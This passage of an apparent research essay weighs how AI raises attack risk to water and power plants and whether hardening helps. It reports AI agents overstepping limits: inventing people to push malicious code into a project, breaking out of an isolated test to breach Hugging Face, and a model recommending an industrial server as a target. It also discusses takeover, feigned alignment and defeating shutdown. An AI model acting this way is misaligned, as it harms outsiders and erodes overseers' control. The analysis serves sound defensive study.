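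The overall trend is more reliable than the exact figures. AISI's set contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer measure the model's limit. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also capped how much text a model could process per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Testing has also become harder to do safely. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted outside their instructions, then resumed most of its work around the start of October.

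The larger caveat for a plant owner is that these tasks test general hacking skills, such as taking software apart to see how it works, so a model that doubles its time horizon on them has not necessarily become twice as good at operating plant equipment such as a chlorine pump.

A company can refuse dangerous requests or close a user's account when its model runs on its own servers, but not when people run their own copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, open-weight models would match a typical leading model from May 2026 between September and December 2026. Matching Mythos Preview may take longer because it was so far ahead of the trend.

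### Planning an attack on a plant

A generalist hacker who reaches a control network still has to work out what to do there. Frenos, a company that tests industrial sites by attacking them with the owners' permission, examined whether AI models can work this out. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. The researchers gave the model an objective and information about the target, and it had to put together the steps but not carry them out.

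Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%.

This spread is hard to explain because Frenos did not name the models. A low score might mean that a model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to help. The difference matters because anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards that make it refuse, while adding missing knowledge is harder. Without the names, readers also cannot compare the ranking with AISI's results. Harry Thomas, Frenos's chief technology officer, told Sabin that a more sophisticated setup could have improved the scores.

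A successful plan is also limited evidence that an attack would work at a real plant. Frenos gave its models information that a real attacker would first have to collect, and a plant rarely matches its documentation exactly. Someone may have replaced a valve or bypassed a faulty sensor years ago without updating the drawings. An attacker then has to notice the mismatch and adapt while the process is running.

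The research framework CritBench tested five earlier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 81 tasks in digital substations, where the equipment that switches and protects power lines communicates over a network. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, the models knew the subject but struggled when they had to interact with a changing environment. GPT-5.1 is several generations old, and Booz Allen's models did adapt when something blocked them. Models have probably become better at applying what they know since then, though the two tests differ too much to measure the improvement.

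### Making an attack work on a particular device

Attackers also need code that works on the exact device they are targeting. A flaw in one PLC may also exist in a related model, but attackers often have to rebuild the code that exploits it. The security company Forescout tested whether AI could do this work and published the results on September 1, 2026.

Researchers who had already built a working attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC) asked Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to adapt it to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer. The test took place in a laboratory, though attackers had hit this general class of device at water utilities in July. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers tried first, crashed the controller but did not get code to run on it. They succeeded with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake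 of Siemens advisories* reports a total of 8 hours and 32 minutes and $535.74 in model usage fees.

The fee excludes the largest expense, which was the researchers' work. They supplied the original attack and steered the model away from false leads and dead ends. Daniel dos Santos, a vice president at Forescout, told Cybersecurity Dive that the model had needed help to decide what to exploit and how. Forescout concluded that the difficulty, cost and expertise involved would probably make this kind of attack less attractive than easier ones for now. That conclusion is more credible because Forescout sells protection for industrial networks and would gain from a more alarming result.

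The test probably understates what AI could do even at the time. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's Astra models have since done much better than both. Nobody has published results from the same controller test with a newer model, so it is unknown how much human help such a model would need today.

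The experiment ended when Claude, trying to extend the working attack, accidentally left the controller permanently unusable. This would be a failure for a spy, but it could force a water utility without a spare controller to operate manually for days. Sabin writes that some equipment on industrial networks is so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack could disrupt it. An unskilled attacker with a capable tool may therefore do real damage without being able to control what kind.

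AI can save a lot of time when experts direct it. In summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could test their protections. *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, published by Anthropic, reports the laboratory's estimate that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. Even if "several weeks" means only two 40-hour weeks, that is about 27 times faster. The estimate is not based on a timed comparison, and Anthropic, which sells the model, took part in the project. The researchers had also built tools for Claude in advance. When one of these failed during a run, Claude replaced it with another known method on its own.

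### AI in real intrusions

The best-documented real case took place at a municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Gambit Security uncovered the wider campaign against Mexican government bodies that it was part of, and Dragos then examined what the intruders had done near the utility's industrial systems. The news site Claw Times summarised Dragos's May 6 report.

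The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and write the software for it, and used OpenAI's GPT models to sort through stolen data. Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them AI-written scripts. One 17,000-line program used only publicly known methods, but Dragos judged that the AI had reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

After the attacker had entered the office network, Claude identified a server connected to the utility's industrial equipment and recommended it as a priority target. The attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems and, as far as Dragos could tell, had no earlier interest in them. For decades small plants have been partly protected because most criminals would not recognise such a server or know why it mattered, but that protection failed in Monterrey.

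Claude prepared automated attempts to log in to the server, and they all failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached any control system or could see how the plant was running. Apparently the password was neither the manufacturer's default nor easy to guess, unlike the passwords at many of the American utilities attacked in July.

The attacker also directed Claude step by step. Dragos stressed that real adversaries could not carry out attacks on industrial targets with AI systems acting on their own. That was a fair description in May 2026, but later laboratory results from Booz Allen and Zero Energy make it a weaker guide to 2027.

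On August 19, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies published advisory AA26-231A, which describes attackers using AI-written scripts against a widely used family of PLCs. The agencies called this "an active threat". They said AI was helping attackers adjust quickly to defences and "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to build such tools. The agencies did not name a culprit, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026).

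The advisory mostly describes preparation. The attackers were looking for controllers exposed to the internet, exploiting known vulnerabilities and developing their tools. The agencies judged that the attackers probably meant to cause physical effects later, and listed equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences, depending on how well an owner had protected the controllers. The advisory is therefore good evidence that attackers are using AI against live industrial targets, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the AI enables.

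Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that this kind of reconnaissance is half of an operation and that the other half takes little effort once the reconnaissance is done. The Triton attack is a reason to doubt the second claim, because the attackers accidentally caused shutdowns after they had reached the safety controllers.

### Does AI mainly save time and expertise?

Industrial equipment is obscure, and learning to attack it used to take enough effort that most hackers chose easier targets. Security specialists largely agree that AI removes much of that effort, including those interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). As Proctor put it, "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time." In their view, AI mostly helps people exploit weaknesses that already exist, and lets more people do so. They generally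 work for security companies, but the federal agencies reached the same conclusion.

The evidence for it comes from quite different situations:

| Case | Starting point | What the AI did | Setting | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Access to the network | Carried out an attack | Simulation without defenders | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Booz Allen, eight scenarios | A breached perimeter | Carried out attacks | Laboratory | Moved physical equipment |
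| Frenos, ten models | Information about the target | Wrote plans | No execution | About 90% success for the top three models |
| Forescout, controller test | A working attack on a similar PLC | Adapted it with expert help | Laboratory | Ran code, later ruined the PLC |
| Monterrey | A foothold in the office network | Wrote software, chose a target, tried to log in | Live utility | Failed to log in |
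| Advisory AA26-231A | Controllers exposed to the internet | Wrote scripts | Live targets | Reconnaissance and preparation |

There is good evidence that AI makes attacks faster. In the government laboratory's water plant experiment and the Monterrey intrusion, AI cut weeks of work to hours, and the AISI and Booz Allen tests finished within hours or minutes.

It is less certain that AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs. In Monterrey, an attacker with no apparent industrial background got as far as a login page, which supports the claim up to that point. But Forescout's specialists had to guide the model throughout, which is evidence against it. The best test would give people without industrial training the same task with and without AI and compare the results. The experiments above measured models working alone or used by experts, so they can't show how far a beginner would get.

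AI is also starting to do more than reuse existing weaknesses. Monterrey, the controller test and the August advisory all involved known methods or flaws, but in Zero Energy the models found routes that the designers had not put in deliberately. Still, attackers rarely need anything new, and a more capable model would have made the July campaign faster but otherwise added little.

There is fairly strong evidence that AI raises *p*, the probability in the earlier formula that somebody takes over a plant's computers, but thinner evidence that it raises *h*, the harm that follows. Neither of the two real cases involved a confirmed change to a physical process. One reason to expect *h* to rise anyway is that attackers' own errors helped limit the damage in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia, and AI is very good at finding errors in software.

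AI may most affect the many sites whose owners have fixed the obvious faults but have relied, often without knowing it, on few attackers understanding their equipment. Less protected sites, such as a utility with default passwords on an exposed controller, were already easy to attack, and better protected ones, such as a nuclear plant with independent safety systems, remain difficult.

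## When hardening would reduce harm from misused or misaligned AI

How much harm hardening prevents depends on the attacker's goals and capabilities. A criminal with an AI tool, an AI agent that breaks rules to finish a task, and an AI system trying to take power would each threaten a plant differently.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces how an AI capability leads to damage. Developers create the capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm and then wider damage. Developers mostly act early in this sequence, for example by training a model to refuse requests or by limiting who can use it. The paper calls measures that act later in the sequence adaptation, because they take the AI as given and change the society around it.

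Bernardi and colleagues describe three forms of adaptation. Avoidance makes dangerous use of AI less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage when it does succeed. If terrorists might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, avoidance could include international agreements on prosecuting them, defence could include sharing information about attacks, and remedy could include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues give these as examples and do not judge how well each would work.

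Hardening is mostly defence and remedy. If a plant faces *n* serious attempts a year, each succeeds with probability *s*, and a success causes harm *h*, the expected yearly harm is roughly

*n* × *s* × *h*

Avoidance lowers *n*, defence lowers *s* and remedy lowers *h*. When *n* × *s* is small, it approximately equals *p* in the earlier formula. Splitting *p* into *n* and *s* is useful because AI can increase the number of attempts without making each one more likely to succeed, or the reverse.

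Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more as AI becomes cheaper to develop. They cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations can afford to train a capable model, one of them is more likely to release its model without safeguards.

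### People who misuse AI

Misuse changes the problem the least. The attackers are the same kinds of criminals, activists and state hackers as in the past decade, but there are more of them and they work faster. They still look for exposed controllers and default passwords, so the usual fixes work. A utility that had taken its controllers off the internet before July 2026 would have closed the attackers' main way in, whether a person or an AI model had written their software.

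A large increase in attempts changes which measures are worth most. Suppose each attempt on a plant has a 1% chance of success and hardening cuts that to 0.1%. With 100 independent attempts a year, hardening reduces the probability of at least one success from about 63% to about 10%. With 1,000 attempts, it reduces it only from nearly 100% to about 63%. A barrier that stops most attempts therefore loses much of its value if AI greatly increases the number of attempts.

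Attempts are not always independent, though. If a controller cannot be reached from the internet, the thousandth attempt to reach it that way fails for the same reason as the first. Attempts that rely on human lapses are closer to independent, since a tired technician may approve a false request one day and refuse it the next. As attempts multiply, owners gain more from removing a route or limiting what an intruder can damage than from making each attempt somewhat harder.

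AI may also weaken the restraint that has kept past damage small. Governments that hack utilities have to consider retaliation. Bernardi and colleagues point out that small non-state groups may be more willing to attack because they have less to fear. These groups have mostly lacked the skill to do much harm to a plant, but AI could give them some of that skill.

Alignment research does less to reduce this kind of harm, because people can still use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) therefore favour a broad portfolio of defences, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controlling access can be the main protection.

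Kapoor and Narayanan make the case in more detail in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue that resilience spreads defences across society, while restricting access to AI relies on a single point of control, so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat the restrictions everywhere at once. They estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. They list power grids among the systems that are poorly defended now.

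Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main historical evidence from software. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Defenders still benefited, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition to such tools can be painful, and recall that 15-year-olds once knocked major websites offline.

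The comparison makes industrial systems look easier to defend than they are. A browser maker can send a fix to millions of people overnight, but many plants cannot install one quickly, and for some controllers no fix exists. Finding a flaw before an attacker does little to help an owner who cannot fix it. The argument for resilience still holds for plants, but it supports putting protections around the equipment more than trying to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

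### Agents that exceed their instructions

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders during tests. Nobody had asked them to, and they had no apparent plan beyond finishing their tasks.

In one incident at AISI between July 25 and 28, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs of a hacking challenge that AISI had given to seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

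In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Someone else suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

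The agents did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior". The term suits an agent that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

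The one-in-five rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards, allowed internet access and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left behind accounts and messages that later agents found and used. AISI established that a model can deceive strangers in pursuit of a task without anyone suggesting it, but could not determine how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

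In the other, larger incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype in an environment without direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

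According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The aim was very narrow for an operation of that size. OpenAI had described it as obtaining the test's solutions, whereas METR concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scoring worked.

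Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI announced that its models had done it five days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had not been aware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. These statements can both be true if staff noticed the activity before they learned that it involved Hugging Face. A utility in the same position could not have counted on a warning from the developer.

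Neither incident involved industrial equipment, and an agent trying to improve its test score would gain nothing by stopping a pump. It could still do damage while pursuing another goal, as Claude did when it accidentally ruined Forescout's laboratory controller. The ordinary barriers would help by giving such an agent fewer ways to reach a plant. But agents may be more persistent than criminals, who usually move on to easier victims. An agent with one task may keep working on the only system that holds what it needs. OpenAI reported that its models used a substantial amount of computing just to reach the internet.

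Punishment does not deter an AI agent directly, though the prospect of a lawsuit may make its developer more careful. In the framework's terms, avoidance has to work through the companies that run agents, and plant owners have to provide defence and remedy themselves.

An agent installed by the plant's operator is harder to guard against because it already has access to the control system. If the operator asks it to reduce the number of alarms, it might raise the alarm thresholds instead of correcting the faults. An independent shutdown circuit would still work, and so would a limit on the settings the agent can choose, provided the agent cannot change that limit.

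Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects mishaps like this to become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct an error. Many plants are already like this, and AI agents add speed and unpredictability. Jackson calls the resulting failures "normal AI accidents" and recommends resilience because no developer can foresee all of them.

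The physical protections should be most reliable against an agent that causes harm as a side effect, because it has no reason to defeat every safeguard that would prevent the harm. The people behind Triton, by contrast, attacked the safety system itself. An agent might still disable a safeguard that gets in the way of its task, so the safety system's independence still matters.

People can also still switch such agents off. In February and March 2026, METR assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises METR's finding that the agents could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them robust against people actively trying to shut them down. That assessment predates the July incidents and several more capable models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,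 METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, so the July incidents were not isolated.

### An AI that deliberately seeks control

The most disputed case is a highly capable AI that wants power and hides this until it can win. No AI system is known to have tried this, so the evidence consists of arguments.

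Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs could threaten people without being cleverer than them. Whoever trains the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human helpers and hide on company servers. AIs from competing companies would not necessarily keep one another in check, because they might cooperate against people.

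*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes such a takeover in detail. In one of its endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in an essay that defensive technology could make this much harder. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted and answered the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the debate. Critics dispute most of the premises behind Buterin's conclusion.

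He argues that a takeover needs particular means, such as disease, hacking or mass persuasion, and that each has countermeasures. Better air filtering, rapid detection of infections and stronger immune defences might together cut the spread of an airborne disease 10- to 20-fold. In computing, he expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, because developers will use AI to find flaws in their code before they release it. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates from an AI-generated survey, which is weak evidence. The argument also applies better to new software than to a controller that a utility bought 15 years ago.

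Buterin also assumes that defenders will become more capable. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI gains almost magical technology while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly the same. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

Kokotajlo agrees that a rival AI could do this if it were aligned and close behind, but he doubts that such an AI would exist. He expects the leading companies to merge or to drive out their competitors, and he thinks a lead of six months would probably be decisive. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that taking over and building physical defences would both take years, so a six-month delay might not matter much. Lukas Finnveden also raised the possibility that several misaligned AIs might cooperate and divide the spoils. Davidson thought that one of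 them might instead expose the others in return for a deal with people.

The defences must also stay out of the hostile AI's control. Buterin accepts this and names three conditions: local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all the defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

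Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, objected that in the scenario AI would produce the defences, and all the best AIs would be allied. They could fail to produce the defences that mattered, or produce poor ones. Davidson suggested that human experts draw up their own list of the 50 most promising projects and compare it with the AI's, since a glaring omission would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that people would not agree that such an omission was strong evidence of bad intent, so an AI could fund impressive projects and neglect the effective ones without being stopped.

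This objection is strong against AI-designed controllers and AI-written software, but much weaker against much of industrial hardening. Relief valves, hand-operated breakers and paper drawings long predate modern AI, and people can test whether a valve opens at its rated pressure without trusting a model. Owners who worry about this case have a reason to choose protections that people can inspect, and to install them before AI does most of the engineering.

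Finally, Buterin argues that partial protection is enough. An AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail in part. This argument holds only if the AI has something to lose by attacking and can wait. An AI that expects its developers to discover its aims and retrain it next month may attack even if the attack will probably fail.

Kokotajlo grants that defences could prevent an AI from winning quickly and cleanly, but he does not accept that they would prevent defeat. He writes that a power grid able to withstand superintelligent hacking would not save France, because the country would still have to beat the AI's army of robots and drones. He therefore thinks the most powerful AIs at any time have to be aligned, while misaligned weaker ones may be tolerable. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, but Kokotajlo points out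 that society handles murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour would not be feasible.

Buterin and Kokotajlo partly agree. Buterin supports alignment work and wants AI development to slow down. Kokotajlo prefers strengthening the defences of potential targets where possible, and agrees that defences have a better chance if powerful AI arrives later. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubted that societies build defences in advance. American water utilities give his doubt some support, since many had not made basic repairs more than two years after a federal warning.

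### Other routes to the same end

Demski also argued that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people could imagine and prepare for. Even a less capable attacker can go around a strong defence, so securing power and water may only push the attack elsewhere.

How much hardening reduces risk depends on whether the attacker has other options. Imagine an AI with a 30% chance of taking control by disrupting infrastructure and a 25% chance of doing so with a biological weapon. If it can make only one attempt, it will choose infrastructure. Perfect security for every plant would then lower the risk only from 30% to 25%, because the AI would switch to the weapon. If the attacker were instead a hacker with the same 30% chance of success who knew only how to attack plants, that security would eliminate the risk.

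Hardening infrastructure would reduce the risk of an AI takeover if the AI had to control that infrastructure to succeed. Suppose the AI must both build a weapon and stop people from cutting its power, and has an independent 50% chance of doing each. Its overall chance of success is 25%. If hardening halved its chance of protecting its power supply, its overall chance would fall to 12.5%, even if nobody did anything about the weapon.

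For most of the routes that Cold Takes describes, plants look like one option among many. An AI that earns money, recruits people and builds weapons in secret would not need to attack a water utility until late, if ever. The July incidents also suggest that agents look for another way when something blocks them. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access and found a way to get it, and an agent at AISI turned from computers to deceiving people. None of these agents was seeking power, but the same persistence would help an agent that was.

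A defence that covered nearly every route to harm would be worth far more than a partial one. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from a future superintelligence. The post argues that if people could stop such a system whenever it tried to do harm, they would be safe from misaligned AI and also from a rogue state, criminal or AI company using an obedient one, which alignment alone would not achieve. But industrial systems would be only one part of such a defence, and their owners can do little about attacks that use biology or persuasion.

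### AI's need for electricity

An AI that wants to survive has a reason not to attack the power grid, because it runs on electricity. A long blackout would eventually shut down the data centres it depends on and stop the work of chip factories and repair crews. An AI seeking control might therefore want the grid to work for as long as people supply its power, which makes it less likely than a terrorist or a hostile state to cause a general blackout.

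An AI's own need for electricity gives limited protection against attacks on infrastructure, and that protection may be temporary. Data centres often have backup generators, and an AI could black out one region while it ran in another. It could also attack water systems or hospitals without cutting off its own power. In *AI 2027*, the AI covers prairies with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone, and by then it no longer needs the human grid.

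People might need to cut the AI's power, which would be difficult because current models already run across multiple data centres, as Vox points out, and a rogue AI could copy itself to other servers. Researchers have begun to study what a government could do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

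In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered more drastic responses: detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), he found that none was reliable and all risked catastrophic side effects.

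Cutting power to selected data centres would do much less damage, but people would need to know where the AI was running, act before it spread, and have control of the switches. An AI that had taken over a grid operator's computers could keep its own supply on and show the control room false readings. Hardening the grid would therefore help people keep the ability to cut power deliberately, which is a separate benefit from preventing blackouts.

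Not every kind of hardening serves that purpose. A grid that nobody can switch off remotely also protects the AI's power supply, unless crews can reach the right breakers and open them by hand. Manual operation would also help even if the AI never attacked a plant, because a country whose water plants can run for weeks without outside networks could shut down parts of the internet with fewer deaths.

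### Where the hedge works

Hardening works best when the attacker is limited in skill, time or choice of target. People using AI tools are usually limited in one of these ways, and so are agents that stray from a task while their developers can still stop them. Hardening is a good hedge when a model's safeguards fail, a test environment fails to contain a model, or an operator gives an agent too much authority. Against a skilled state attacker with long-standing access to a plant, barriers at the edge of the network are less useful, and most of the benefit comes from independent safety systems and fast recovery.

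The protection probably weakens gradually as AI becomes more capable. A misaligned system somewhat better than human hackers might get into many plants but still fail to defeat a mechanical valve, or take so long that someone notices. The delay helps if people use it to find the system and shut it down. A system that outmatches every defender, has the trust of governments and designs their equipment could easily defeat a hardened water plant's protections, or ignore the plant. In that case, Kokotajlo is right that the outcome depends mainly on whether the most powerful AI is aligned.

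Researchers disagree about how much weight to give that extreme. Kapoor and colleagues criticise the view that superintelligence will overcome every practical obstacle, and expect human organisations to keep setting the pace of change. Jackson argues that many possible futures lie between abundance and extinction, with AI incidents that each cost millions to billions of dollars. In those futures, hardening would not need to stop a superintelligence to pay for itself many times over.

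Mengesha (2026) finds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Plant owners then have to choose which protections to buy first. Protections cover the widest range of cases if they work without identifying the attacker and people can test them without AI help.

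## Protective measures and how well they work

Protecting a controller can take anything from an afternoon's work to years of redesigning the process around it. The usual measures, roughly from least to most expensive, are taking devices off the public internet, fixing passwords and remote access, separating networks, installing one-way data links, monitoring, adding physical limits, and preparing to run the plant by hand. The order varies between plants, since a relief valve can cost less than a year of monitoring. No one has tested these measures in a randomized trial across plants, so the evidence comes from incidents, surveys and laboratory tests.

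### Taking devices off the public internet

A controller that anyone can connect to is protected only by its own defences, which are often weak or missing. If nobody needs the connection, a technician can easily remove it by unplugging a modem or changing a firewall rule. If staff need remote access, CISA recommends routing it through a gateway or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that only approved users can open.

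Reducing a controller's exposure protects it whether or not its manufacturer has fixed its flaws. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a post by a consultancy that advises plant owners, argues that owners facing faster attackers should reduce exposure rather than install updates faster, which most plants cannot do. The July attacks on water systems support this argument. Forescout found no confirmation that the attackers had exploited any known software flaw, so a fully updated controller might have been just as vulnerable.

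Disconnecting controllers from the internet fails when owners don't know which ones are connected. Forescout found that about 70% of the exposed US controllers from one large manufacturer were on mobile phone networks, often at remote sites where a contractor may have installed the modem years ago. Disconnection also doesn't stop an intruder who gets in through the office network or a technician's laptop.

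Owners have been slow to act. The number of exposed controllers from that manufacturer fell by 47% between March 2020 and June 2026, from 7,814 to 4,169, but Forescout counted 4,407 in early August, days after the attacks. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* reports that exposure of the make of controller attacked in Aliquippa fell by only 2.8% between June 2025 and March 2026. Geller's *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (October 2026) reported that warnings and hacking campaigns had made little difference to overall exposure.

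*European Refrigeration Controller Exposure* (Lake, 2026) describes a more encouraging case, a decline in exposed refrigeration controllers that the French authorities had named in an emergency alert. Owners may respond better to an urgent warning about a specific product than to general advice, though one case cannot establish that.

### Passwords and remote access

Manufacturers often ship equipment with a standard password that anyone can look up. Changing it takes minutes per device, but staff also have to travel to each site and store the new passwords safely. Some owners had not switched on password protection. According to the FBI and EPA, the July attackers switched it on and set their own passwords.

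The Monterrey intrusion, in which all of Claude's login attempts failed, is the best evidence that a good password helps against an attacker using AI.

Long, random passwords still protect against faster guessing. Ampyx Cyber cites a Microsoft report on hackers who used an AI tool to make 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute across accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. At that rate, an attacker could try 10,000 common passwords in under four minutes, but trying every 12-character combination of letters and digits would take about two trillion years.

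Multi-factor authentication reduces the risk from stolen passwords by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical token. In November 2026, the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, published a survey of 696 industrial security practitioners. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 31% of the incidents they described involved compromised login details that worked on both office and industrial systems. The previous year's survey attributed half of all incidents to unauthorised external access, yet only 13% of organisations had fully implemented advanced controls on remote access (SANS, 2025).

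Attackers can also exploit the gateway itself. Hinton reports that 24% of incidents in the 2026 survey involved an exploited firewall or other device at the edge of the network. But an owner can usually update a gateway without stopping the pumps, so a flaw there is easier to fix than one in a PLC. Forescout, which sells security products, recommends gateways that send the remote user only an image of the control screen. The user's computer then never exchanges messages with the controller, which makes it harder for malicious software on that computer to reach the controller.

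A password on a controller may not protect it from every command, because many control protocols do not check who sent a message. Some older controllers also accept only short passwords. The gateway has to provide most of the protection for these devices.

### Separating office and control networks

Staff open emails and browse the web on the office network, so an intruder is likely to get in there first. Network separation, also called segmentation, puts a firewall between that network and the plant and permits only a few named connections. In a stricter design, both sides exchange data through an intermediate zone and no office computer contacts a PLC directly. The equipment is fairly cheap. Most of the expense is the time engineers spend finding out which machines depend on one another, since blocking the wrong connection could stop the plant.

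Practitioners surveyed by SANS in 2023 named intrusions that spread from office IT into industrial networks as the leading initial route of attack, at 38%. Separating the two networks addresses this route and can also make it easier to keep a plant running after an office intrusion. A company that has tested its separation has less reason to shut down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did, although it may still need its office systems for billing and deliveries.

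A firewall gives little protection against an attacker who uses a connection it permits. In 2015, intruders entered the office networks of Ukrainian power companies, stole login details and then used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control systems. Outside suppliers create a similar problem. SANS has warned that compromising one supplier can give an attacker leverage over dozens of plant owners.

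Owners also tend to overestimate how well they have separated their networks. The 2023 survey found that they were more confident in that separation than their checks justified. The 16 minutes that AI models needed in Booz Allen's laboratory suggest that a poorly maintained barrier delays an attacker by minutes rather than days.

Some plants cannot easily separate their networks. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, raised this objection to a November report from an industry coalition. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, quotes him as calling the advice good but 15 or 20 years late. He argues that isolating decades-old systems can itself disrupt essential services. His objection is about the pace and cost of the work, and an owner can still start by removing the connections that nobody uses.

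### One-way data links

A one-way data link, or data diode, lets information leave the plant but physically prevents anything from coming back. A typical design has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a light detector on the office side, so managers can see the flow and the chlorine residual but can't change the set point. Ordinary network messages need a reply, so a computer on each side imitates the missing half of the exchange.

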